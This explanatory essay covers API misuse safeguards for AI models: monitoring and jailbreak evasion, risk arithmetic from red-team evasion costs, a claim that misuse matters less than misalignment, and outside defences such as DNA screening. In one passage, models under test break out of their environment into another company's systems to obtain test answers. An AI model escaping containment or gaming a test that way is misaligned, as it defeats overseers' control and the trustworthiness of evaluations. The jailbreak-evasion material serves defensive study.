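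A provider that measures only the average catch rate can miss this problem. Suppose that half of all attackers have such a jailbreak, and that the monitors catch 10% of the other half's queries. The average catch rate is still 5% per query, but half of the attackers finish a 100-query attack, compared with 0.6% if every query had an independent 5% chance of being caught.

Greenblatt says his proposal fails if a user can jailbreak the model and also consistently evade the monitors, which is the main reason to use monitors that differ from each other. He would test the system by having red teams of biology and AI experts attempt about 50 varied queries, and would expect the monitors to catch them with very high probability. The red teams would know the general design and could practise on a copy built from open-weight models. This test measures the risk that matters, which is that one person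 gets through a whole series of queries.

Attackers can also share jailbreaks. If one of them posts a jailbreak online, 200 attempts no longer give the provider 200 independent chances to stop an attack. Most of the attempts may succeed until the provider finds and fixes the flaw.

Companies have put only part of this proposal into practice. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on classifiers that block answers immediately, which gives attackers the kind of feedback that Greenblatt wanted to deny them. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use slower, more accurate classifiers to find jailbreaks after the fact, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The records it now keeps for its strongest models make this kind of review more practical.

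### Why cybercrime can tolerate more misses

Greenblatt expects cybercrime to need less reliable monitoring than bioterrorism. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is far better than they are, it mainly makes their work cheaper, so the damage grows with the amount of work the model does. He suggests that letting through no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which works out at $1,000 per query. At that rate, if the provider misses 300 queries from one criminal, the expected damage is $300,000, whereas 300 missed queries from a bioterrorist could contribute to a pandemic.

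Cybercrime is harder to control in other ways. A provider can keep biology out of its main model, but it can't remove hacking knowledge without making the model much worse at programming, so its monitors have to cover all traffic at low cost. Greenblatt suggests cheap monitors for everything, more expensive ones for a random sample and for anything suspicious, and human review of perhaps 0.01% of queries. The provider may also be unable to check every customer's identity, which weakens its bans. It could then estimate the total damage from the misuse it finds, and require identification if that total passes a limit.

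This argument works for crimes whose harm builds up gradually, such as fraud and extortion, but not for a single attack that disables a power grid. It also weakens as models surpass human hackers. OpenAI now places GPT-6 Astra at the highest cyber level in its framework, which makes Greenblatt's assumption about the models' abilities harder to rely on.

Anthropic also judges cyber jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker can already do. After Fable 5 returned in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it provides more than what is widely available, or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. The same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Help finding a particular flaw is very useful before anyone else knows about the flaw,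 but of almost no use once ordinary scanning tools can find it.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Greenblatt's arithmetic gives the chance of catching one attacker, but it doesn't show how much risk remains or whether that risk is low enough for a release. Clymer and colleagues tried to answer these questions in a safety case published in May 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which contributed to the work, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers need a way to connect safeguard tests with release decisions.

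The calculation starts with the number of requests that each red team member has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. These counts give an *evasion-cost curve*, which shows how much time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get a given number of answers. Answers can also receive partial credit, from 0 if they are useless to 1 if they are as helpful as the unguarded model's.

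Bans would constantly interrupt these tests, so the developer measures their effect separately. When a red teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds a time penalty to that person's total. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

Experts then supply two more estimates. A *time-cost curve* shows how an attacker's chance of success rises with the time spent on the project. The developer needs one curve for a world without the assistant and one for a world where the assistant has no safeguards. A *willingness-to-pay distribution*, measured in time, shows how long attackers would keep trying before giving up.

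The developer now uses the evasion-cost curve to work out the chance of success with safeguards. Suppose that an attacker using the unguarded assistant makes Q useful requests per day, and so reaches request number r after r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also needs E(r) days of evasion to get that far. The attacker reaches the same point in the project, but later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

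Here p is the chance of success after the given time. To get the yearly risk in each case, the developer averages this chance over the times at which attackers give up, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Subtracting the risk with no assistant gives the added risk. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the curve for the unguarded assistant, which must be a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for the world without one.)

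### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack, and 600 give up after one month, 300 after three months and 100 after a year. With an unguarded assistant, each makes ten useful requests a month. Safeguards add six days of evasion per request, so a month's progress now takes three months. A person who lasts three months gets only as far as they would have in one month without safeguards, and a person who lasts a year gets as far as they would have in four.

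| Time before giving up | Attackers | Successes with no assistant | Successes with unguarded assistant | Successes with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 600 | 0 | 6 (1%) | 0 |
| 3 months | 300 | 0 | 12 (4%) | 3 (1%) |
| 12 months | 100 | 4 (4%) | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 4 | 28 | 8 |

The unguarded assistant adds 24 successes and the guarded one adds four, so the safeguards remove five-sixths of the added risk. Most of the people they stop lose patience and give up, even though it is still possible to get any request answered.

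This may still not be enough. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the unguarded assistant would add 2,400 expected deaths a year and the guarded one 400. A developer with a threshold of 100 expected deaths a year could not release even the guarded assistant. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the evasion time would fall towards zero and the figures in the last column would approach those in the column before it.

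Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can choose them so that any error overstates the risk. For instance, the model is probably too pessimistic because it counts a ban only as lost time and leaves out the fear of prison. Other simplifications may make it too optimistic. It assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, but a capable assistant might tempt more people to try.

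### Novices with predictable questions

The safety case covers only novices. Experts are harder to detect because they need less advice, so they make fewer queries for monitors to catch, and their questions look more like ordinary research.

Recent cases suggest that providers also have to worry about trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report's five biological cases involved researchers whose work could have helped weapons development, and Anthropic banned accounts in response. A safety case limited to novices would not have covered these researchers. The bans show that monitoring can find skilled users, but not what share of them it finds, and research that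 could help make a weapon isn't necessarily an attempt to make one.

The developer also has to test the right requests. Threat experts write a set that covers each stage of an attack, and they keep it from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune its classifiers to the test. Red teamers may reword or split up requests and start with the easiest ones. This freedom makes the test stricter, because real attackers have to ask for what they need next.

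A problem remains if attackers need something that the experts didn't include, or can learn enough from questions that seem harmless. Anthropic considers the second possibility unlikely because its classifiers block a broad range of topics. Coverage is harder in areas with many routes to harm. For malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests especially close to legitimate programming. If the red team can't get answers to these, it probably can't get answers to more obviously harmful ones, though the developer would still need evidence for this.

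### A red team at least as good as the attackers

If the red team is less capable than the attackers, the evasion-cost curve will overstate how hard the safeguards are to evade. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire people with a record of beating safeguards, pay them well for success and replace those who do badly. Red teamers should have at least the information and resources that a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale online. They should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder profits if the model passes.

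Such a team can fairly easily outperform the average novice. But the most talented users of a popular model can publish the jailbreaks they find, so the red team also monitors the places where people trade them. In the safety case, the developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

Anthropic's main ongoing test is a bounty programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme would work less well if others would pay more for a jailbreak, so it looks for signs of such a market. It also points out that a buyer would risk detection. The seller would have to find customers who want the jailbreak for an attack and won't report it for the bounty.

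These tests are less convincing as evidence about attacks by states. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company may in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its present methods can simulate. It wants to have a largely automated red team by January 2027 that outperforms the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. Until a developer has something like this, its evasion-cost curves support claims about individuals and small groups, but not about a government with a large team working on jailbreaks.

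### A month to make repairs

The safety case requires the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues test this limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk takes time to rise because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. With the example's settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so the developer has time to respond.

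The month is arbitrary, and far too long if attackers can do serious damage in days. Clymer and colleagues leave threats this fast as an open problem. The problem applies especially to cyberattacks, since an attacker with working code doesn't have to grow or transport anything.

As of February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all the jailbreaks it knew about except the most recent, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. The June patch for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, and the model was offline the whole time. Taking a model offline is the safest response but also the most expensive, and in that case Anthropic did it because of a government order. A safety case that relies on restricting access needs some reason to believe that the company would do so voluntarily.

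Anthropic had predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Someone with a finished list of questions could save them for a day when one was available. Waiting would help less in a project where each question depends on the result of the last experiment, which is the kind Anthropic expects.

### Keeping the safeguards switched on

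All these calculations assume that the safeguards are running. Clymer and colleagues support this assumption partly by observing that nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. They don't discuss whether the developer might leave them off by mistake.

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people, mostly vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no reviewer would have received an alert.

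Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely. It changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". An attacker hired by one of the vendors would have needed no jailbreak, and the evasion-cost curve for the public API would not have shown this.

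## The case that API misuse is a small part of catastrophic risk

Even excellent API safeguards could leave most catastrophic risk in place. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argued in August 2025 that misuse through an API is "a relatively small problem". He thought some companies' safeguards were probably good enough for the models of the time. But he thought almost all the risk comes from more powerful future models, and that the hard problems with those are misalignment and the theft of weights by states.

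He gives his reasons in one sentence of a footnote. A longer version of the argument appears in the comments on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a 2025 post in which Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team, invited machine-learning specialists to join the team. A critical commenter argues that most people who could do this job could do something better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment.

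### Why misuse might matter less

Stein-Perlman calls misuse "smallish" beside some other risks, in a footnote that doesn't defend the ranking. One reason for it is that a person who wants to kill a great many people has to stay motivated for months, ask the model the right questions and solve whatever problems it can't. A misaligned model that escaped its developer's control could supply the skill and persistence itself. It might also be harder to stop, since a provider can close a terrorist's account but can't shut down a model running on computers that nobody has found. Models have already done some harm that no user asked for. In mid-2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test.

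If one model refuses an attacker, they can also turn to open weights, a hosted model with weak safeguards or a stolen copy. Stein-Perlman concludes that a company only has to keep its model from adding to the help available from those sources. Suppose an attacker has 100 questions, and a leading model could answer all of them while a free open-weight model could answer 70. Blocking those 70 on the leading model would delay hardly anyone. Only blocking the other 30 matters, and their number shrinks each time a better open model comes out.

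Companies have written similar reasoning into their policies. In August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if other developers went without them. OpenAI set the most conditions. It would have to confirm that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic reasoned that if other developers went without safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it promised to press the US government to act in that case. xAI's policy had no such clause.

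Stein-Perlman doubted that OpenAI would ever need its clause, because its safety standards were so vague that it could always say it met them. But in a comment collected in *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*, he thought the clause would do some good if it ever mattered, because a company that can openly admit its safeguards are inadequate has slightly less reason to deceive its staff and the public about them.

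This way of measuring risk can go wrong when every company uses it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if developers compare new models only with existing ones, total risk could grow exponentially. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk the previous one left, no single release looks alarming, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, with some comparing a model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Stein-Perlman could accept all this, since his premise is about how much good one company can do while the others carry on as they are.

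He also thinks that companies largely know how to prevent misuse through an API. According to the comment on Orr's post, the solution is also on track to be cheap, and the low-cost classifiers described by Cunningham and colleagues support this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's monitoring proposal, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, went further, suggesting that safety culture was probably the only bottleneck.

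Companies still have to apply what they know. Stein-Perlman judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though neither had a complete safety case. He found that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and he considered xAI's claims dubious. He added that even adequate safeguards might not always be running. At the time, Anthropic's biological classifiers were switched off on its human feedback platforms.

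Stein-Perlman also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic. In the worst case, companies could then stop offering their models widely. Such early warning is plausible for most cybercrime but much less so for a pandemic, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe, and the only warning would come from failed attempts and arrests. A company that withdrew a model would probably keep using it internally, so the risks of misalignment and weight theft would remain, which is another reason for Stein-Perlman to prioritize them.

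According to the comment on Orr's post, most of the risk from API misuse comes from other companies' models, and better safeguards at Anthropic probably won't spread to them. A discovery about misalignment, by contrast, might improve safety at several companies.

### Multiplying the shares

Stein-Perlman puts no numbers on any of this, but the argument has the structure of a product:

share of catastrophic risk removed = misuse's share of the total × share of misuse passing through APIs × the company's share of that × fraction its safeguards prevent

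Here are two sets of invented inputs:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse's share of catastrophic risk | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of misuse passing through APIs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The company's share of that | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fraction its safeguards prevent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of catastrophic risk removed | 2.4% | 19.2% |

The results differ by a factor of eight, although the safeguards are equally good in both cases. Perfect safeguards would raise the figures only to 3% and 24%. Someone who expects open-weight models to stay close behind the leading models, and who worries mostly about misalignment, will choose inputs like those in the low case. The high case suits someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely and that a few hosted models will stay well ahead. Neither set of inputs is absurd, so the product alone can't show whether API misuse is a small problem.

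Multiplying fractions also makes the effect of almost any work look small, so a fair comparison has to apply the same calculation to other work. Suppose misalignment makes up 60% of the risk, one company's models account for 30% of that, and the company's alignment research prevents a tenth of its share. The research then removes 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.8% of the total risk, which is less than the safeguards remove in the low case. If every company adopts the results, the figure rises to 6%. Much of the case for preferring alignment work therefore depends on the claim that it spreads between companies and safeguards don't.

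Multiplying the factors assumes that a blocked attack never happens. If attackers cause half of the prevented harm anyway by using another model, the two results fall to 1.2% and 9.6%. The last factor should therefore include only the harm that attackers don't go on to cause by another route.

Safeguards can also make the other routes worse for attackers. In a separate discussion, Orr suggested that a pause by the leading developers would slow open-weight developers too, because they keep up largely by distilling leading models. If Orr is right about distillation, a provider that prevents it through its API also holds back the models that blocked attackers would turn to. The product leaves out this benefit because it counts only misuse of the provider's own models.

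The second factor depends on what counts as misuse. Buck Shlegeris, in *Buck's Shortform*, distinguishes weak actors who gain dangerous abilities from people who are already powerful and use AI to gain far more power, for example through a coup. Refusal training mainly stops the weak actors.

This makes it easy to overstate what safeguards achieve. If we add seizures of power to the low case, misuse's share of the total might rise from 0.2 to 0.4. None of the added risk passes through the checks on customers, so the share passing through APIs falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the result is still 2.4%. Someone who raises the first share but forgets to lower the second gets 4.8%. Shlegeris thinks many discussions of misuse conflate the two threats in this way, which could lead people to overinvest in technical measures against the lesser threat.

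One commenter replied that robust refusals could hinder a company's leader too. The ordinary model would probably refuse to help with a takeover, so the leader would need a version without refusal training. The company could have procedures restricting access to it. The commenter agreed that such refusals would do almost nothing against more routine abuses of power, such as closer surveillance of dissidents.

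### Total importance and the next hour of work

Removing a small share of a large risk can still save many lives. If there were a 10% chance of a catastrophe that killed a billion people, removing 2.4% of that risk would save 2.4 million lives on average. Neither Stein-Perlman nor Greenblatt suggests that companies stop guarding their APIs. The comment on Orr's post addresses the narrower question of where one more capable person would do the most good.

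The value of more work on safeguards depends on how much more misuse it can prevent. Suppose that ten engineers could either remove 0.3% of all catastrophic risk by working on misalignment, or join a safeguards team and raise the fraction of misuse it prevents from 0.80 to 0.84. Joining the team would remove another 0.12% of all catastrophic risk in the low case and 0.96% in the high case, so they should join it in the high case and work on misalignment in the low one.

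Suppose instead that the team has already found most of the improvements, and the ten new engineers can raise the fraction only from 0.80 to 0.81. Even in the high case, they then remove only 0.24% of all catastrophic risk, so misalignment is again the better choice for them. The company would still be reckless to drop the safeguards, which prevent almost a fifth of all catastrophic risk.

The same reasoning can favour working on safeguards at a company that has neglected them. If ten engineers there could raise the fraction from 0.2 to 0.7, they would remove 1.5% of all risk in the low case, five times what they could achieve on misalignment. So if the remedy is known and cheap, that is a reason to help a weak team rather than join a strong one, provided that the weak team's leaders will use the help.

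Stein-Perlman makes a similar distinction in his advice for AI companies. For a relatively responsible company, he thinks security and AI control (measures that keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned) matter most. He wants an irresponsible company, roughly, to become a responsible one by adopting an excellent safety policy.

### Influence on other companies

In the comments on the hiring post, Orr fully agreed that alignment work is very important, but disputed that Anthropic's safeguards help only Anthropic. He expected a race to the top, in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others to match it. He had worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, and said what Anthropic did had meaningfully influenced him there.

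This testimony comes from one person, but one in a position to know, and it contradicts the claim that other companies don't copy the safeguards. In the low case, the share of risk removed would double to 4.8% if companies that account for another 30% of API misuse copied the safeguards, and would reach 8% if all companies did.

Other developers can copy a method only if they know about it. Orr told a commenter that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. The January 2026 paper on classifiers that need less compute gave other companies a design they could use, along with its compute requirements and error rates. But weak safeguards could also spread from one company to the others, through the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

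### Transfer to misalignment

Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the work might also reduce the risk from misalignment, since its methods and the policies and political support it generates might carry over. The commenter thought it reasonable to think that a safeguards job could reduce misalignment risk as much as a job on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who deliberately aimed to do so. But the commenter said people who care most about misalignment should still prefer the alignment team unless they have a particular advantage in safeguards or an especially exciting project there.

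A company that has built the kind of monitoring system described in Greenblatt's proposal, published by Redwood Research, could also use it to monitor a model's own actions during internal use. Greenblatt thinks this style of work transfers well to AI control, but he expects the solutions to API misuse and to catastrophic misalignment to be mostly separate in practice.

Some misuse safeguards don't carry over to misaligned models. Passport checks and the threat of prison deter human attackers but not a misaligned model. A company loses little by banning a suspicious customer, but it would lose a lot by shutting out a model that does much of its research. Monitoring a capable model also differs from monitoring human attackers, because the model may know a lot about how monitoring systems work.

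Stein-Perlman has suggested a measure that would address both misuse and misalignment. A company could keep several versions of a model. The default version would lack dangerous abilities and know little about AI risk, safety research and how companies evaluate models. Staff would use a more knowledgeable version only when they needed one. This resembles Greenblatt's plan to keep biology out of the main model, but it also withholds knowledge that could help a misaligned model deceive its testers.

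### People who rank misuse higher

Many experts rank misuse near the top of their concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, compared with 23.5% for the centralisation of power and 21.6% for dangerous capabilities of AI systems. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

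These figures somewhat support a higher first factor in the product, but the lead is narrow, and almost three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three. The question was about harm within about five years, while Stein-Perlman is mostly concerned with models more powerful than today's. An expert who fears an attack planned with an open-weight model would also have chosen weapons and cyberattacks, so the survey doesn't measure how much of the danger comes through APIs.

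Forecasts of particular catastrophes are closer to the estimates we need for the product. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of ability. To turn such a figure into a share of the total risk, we would also need an estimate for misalignment, and there are no past misalignment catastrophes to base one on.

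The shares may also change as companies make progress. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard both dangers as severe and argue that reducing one can increase the other. A model that reliably does what people want is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

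Suppose misalignment accounts for 60 of 100 units of total risk, misuse for 20 and everything else for 20. Alignment research then halves the risk from misalignment to 30 but raises the risk from misuse to 30. The total falls to 80, so the research was well worth doing, but misuse's share rises from 20% to 37.5%. Stein-Perlman's ranking could therefore be right today and become wrong because people acted on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend reducing the misuse risk that aligned models would bring by making models more robust to attack and through AI control and, especially, good governance.

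## The case for relying on defences outside AI companies

Some researchers expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever the leading companies do. If they are right, someone planning an attack will eventually have a capable model with no safeguards, and society will have to stop the attack at a later step, such as when the attacker orders DNA or tries to break into a hospital's computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad range of defences in addition to aligning the models.

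Kapoor and Narayanan made the case for resilience at greater length earlier in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue against government control over which models companies may release, but don't object to a company guarding its own API. They think any strategy that depends on keeping models away from attackers is brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would then be greater if society had prepared no other defences.

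### Why abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave an early explanation of the spread. Better chips and better algorithms let developers get more performance from the same spending:

performance next year from a given investment > performance this year from the same investment

As training gets cheaper, the richest developers reach new abilities first, and everyone else can afford them a little later. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

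Pilz and colleagues report that algorithmic progress in image recognition halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months, while chdip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. If both trends held for a language model that cost $100 million to train, training an equally good model would cost about $28 million a year later and $2.2 million after three years. Language models may not follow the same trends. If a developer publishes its model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train their own.

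Toner concludes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policy can keep track of the most advanced models but can't contain any given ability for long. Training the newest model takes a huge computing cluster, which a government can find. Giving a model the ability to help a novice make a pathogen takes less computing power every year, until such a model runs on a gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, so that inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land.

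### Buying time to adapt

Toner still sees value in delay. She calls the period between a leading model gaining an ability and attackers getting it an *adaptation buffer*, during which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and by testing models early enough to forecast which abilities will come next. API safeguards therefore have a temporary role in the resilience view.

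The delay helps only if defenders use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models a policy in which selected defenders get a model first and the public gets it later. The defenders benefit from their head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If both the defenders' and the attackers' times follow exponential distributions, then:

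chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the average time defenders need, λ is one divided by the average time attackers need, and τ is the length of the head start, all in years. The paper's baseline for sophisticated attackers is about 1.05 years. With that figure and some invented values for the rest, the formula gives:

| Average time defenders need | Success with a 3-month head start | Success with a 1-year head start |
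|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 93% |
| 6 months | 35% | 64% |
| 2 years | 10% | 26% |
| 5 years | 4% | 12% |

Three months' warning helps a software company a great deal if it can ship a fix in a month, but does almost nothing for a health ministry that needs five years to build vaccine factories. Even a year's warning would not help the ministry much.

Restricting a model can also delay defenders. In the paper's baseline, ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years to find a substitute for a model they can't use, which is longer than the attackers take. After one year, 61% of the attackers have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show why companies that restrict a model often let vetted defenders use it.

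Toner accepts that adaptation might not work. Attacks could still do enormous damage if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if the necessary changes prove very hard. She also limits the argument to misuse, because society has long experience of bad actors getting stronger tools but no experience of machines more capable than people.

### Stopping DNA orders

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds an ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. API safeguards act on the second stage. Outside defences can make harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding or limit the damage afterwards.

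In DNA synthesis screening, companies that sell synthetic DNA compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop an attacker from turning a digital design into physical material, wherever the design came from. The Frontier Model Forum notes that screening is limited by the quality of its databases and that attackers can use stolen identities.

In the United States, screening was voluntary until the government issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages and won't all apply until October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening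 real progress, but wasn't sure that the agency in charge would get the money to carry it out.

The policy leaves large gaps. It directly binds federal grantees, who are mostly not the people it is meant to stop, since a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will respond by screening all their customers, but thinks some of the technical wording is too loose. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, suppliers abroad or other ways of altering DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress could extend screening to all buyers by passing legislation that has already been drafted.

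Even without a treaty, foreign suppliers could adopt American screening rules to keep their American customers, as Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts under way.

Even supporters expect progress to take years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want it to stay hard to tell which suppliers would let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a given order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of failure, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening entirely by ordering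 from them.

### Detecting outbreaks

Disease surveillance limits the damage after someone has released a pathogen. Hospitals report unusual illnesses, laboratories sequence samples, and some cities test their wastewater. These measures don't save the first victims, but they let health officials respond before the infection spreads further. If cases double every three days, officials who notice an outbreak 12 days earlier face one-sixteenth as many cases.

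They also need to be able to respond to a warning. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly make large amounts of a new vaccine. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

This defence is far from ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US biosecurity system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats, with tools that haven't kept up with technology.

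### Police and courts

Law enforcement can interrupt an attack at any step before the harm if investigators find out in time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the threat of being punished after a crime also discourages others from trying.

The basic laws have existed for a long time. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode as an early example of the debate over how far to restrict people's freedom when a new technology brings risks.

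Leads are scarcer, though a suspicious DNA order can provide one, as can a report from an AI provider, such as those Anthropic has promised to give the US government. But the Frontier Model Forum considers it hard to build trusted channels for sharing such information, especially between companies and governments or across borders. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no provider sees the use, so none can report it. The threat of prison also does little to deter people who expect to die in the attack, or hackers whose own government protects them.

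### Finding and patching software flaws

A cyberattack often depends on a flaw in the target's software. If the owner fixes the flaw first, that attack fails even if the attacker has an excellent model. Kapoor and Narayanan see an encouraging precedent in fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match. Defenders gained a great deal from these tools, partly because they know their own systems better than an outsider does.

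Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the internet's earlier transitions caused harm. For a while, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to be at real risk this time, because they often lack the staff to defend themselves. So in 2026 this defence is well developed at large technology companies but patchy almost everywhere else.

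### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the autumn, defences outside AI companies were tested by a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that staff at Calif, a security company, discovered in early August how an attacker could seize control of machines that run PHP. They had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

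On October 20, details leaked onto public forums with a severity score of 10 out of 10 (the real score was 9.2), and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The PHP team released emergency fixes the next day. Many operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took their sites offline until they could install the fixes. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, said this downtime was a precaution and didn't mean that anyone had hacked the sites.

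Unpatched servers were in real danger. Deniz (2026) reports in *php2shell*, a developer's account of updating more than 300 websites in a day, that a researcher broke into one in about 19 hours. The server had been set up as a challenge, with $2,000 in Bitcoin on it. Deniz credits the speed of the updates to an inventory of which servers ran which version. Owners of older, unsupported versions got only minimal repairs.

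Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that by October 30 the expected wave of attacks had largely failed to arrive. Whittaker added that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024, but the bugs had stayed in place because nobody could exploit them. In November, Ferreira (2026) confirmed in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the maintainers had known. Ferreira's headline also describes the attack as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with Whittaker's account. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

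The absence of a disaster doesn't settle that question, since the shutdowns and rapid patching may have prevented one. The episode does support the resilience view in one important way, because defenders with a strong model found a working attack before criminals were known to have one, and thousands of organisations then protected themselves without anyone controlling the attackers' tools.

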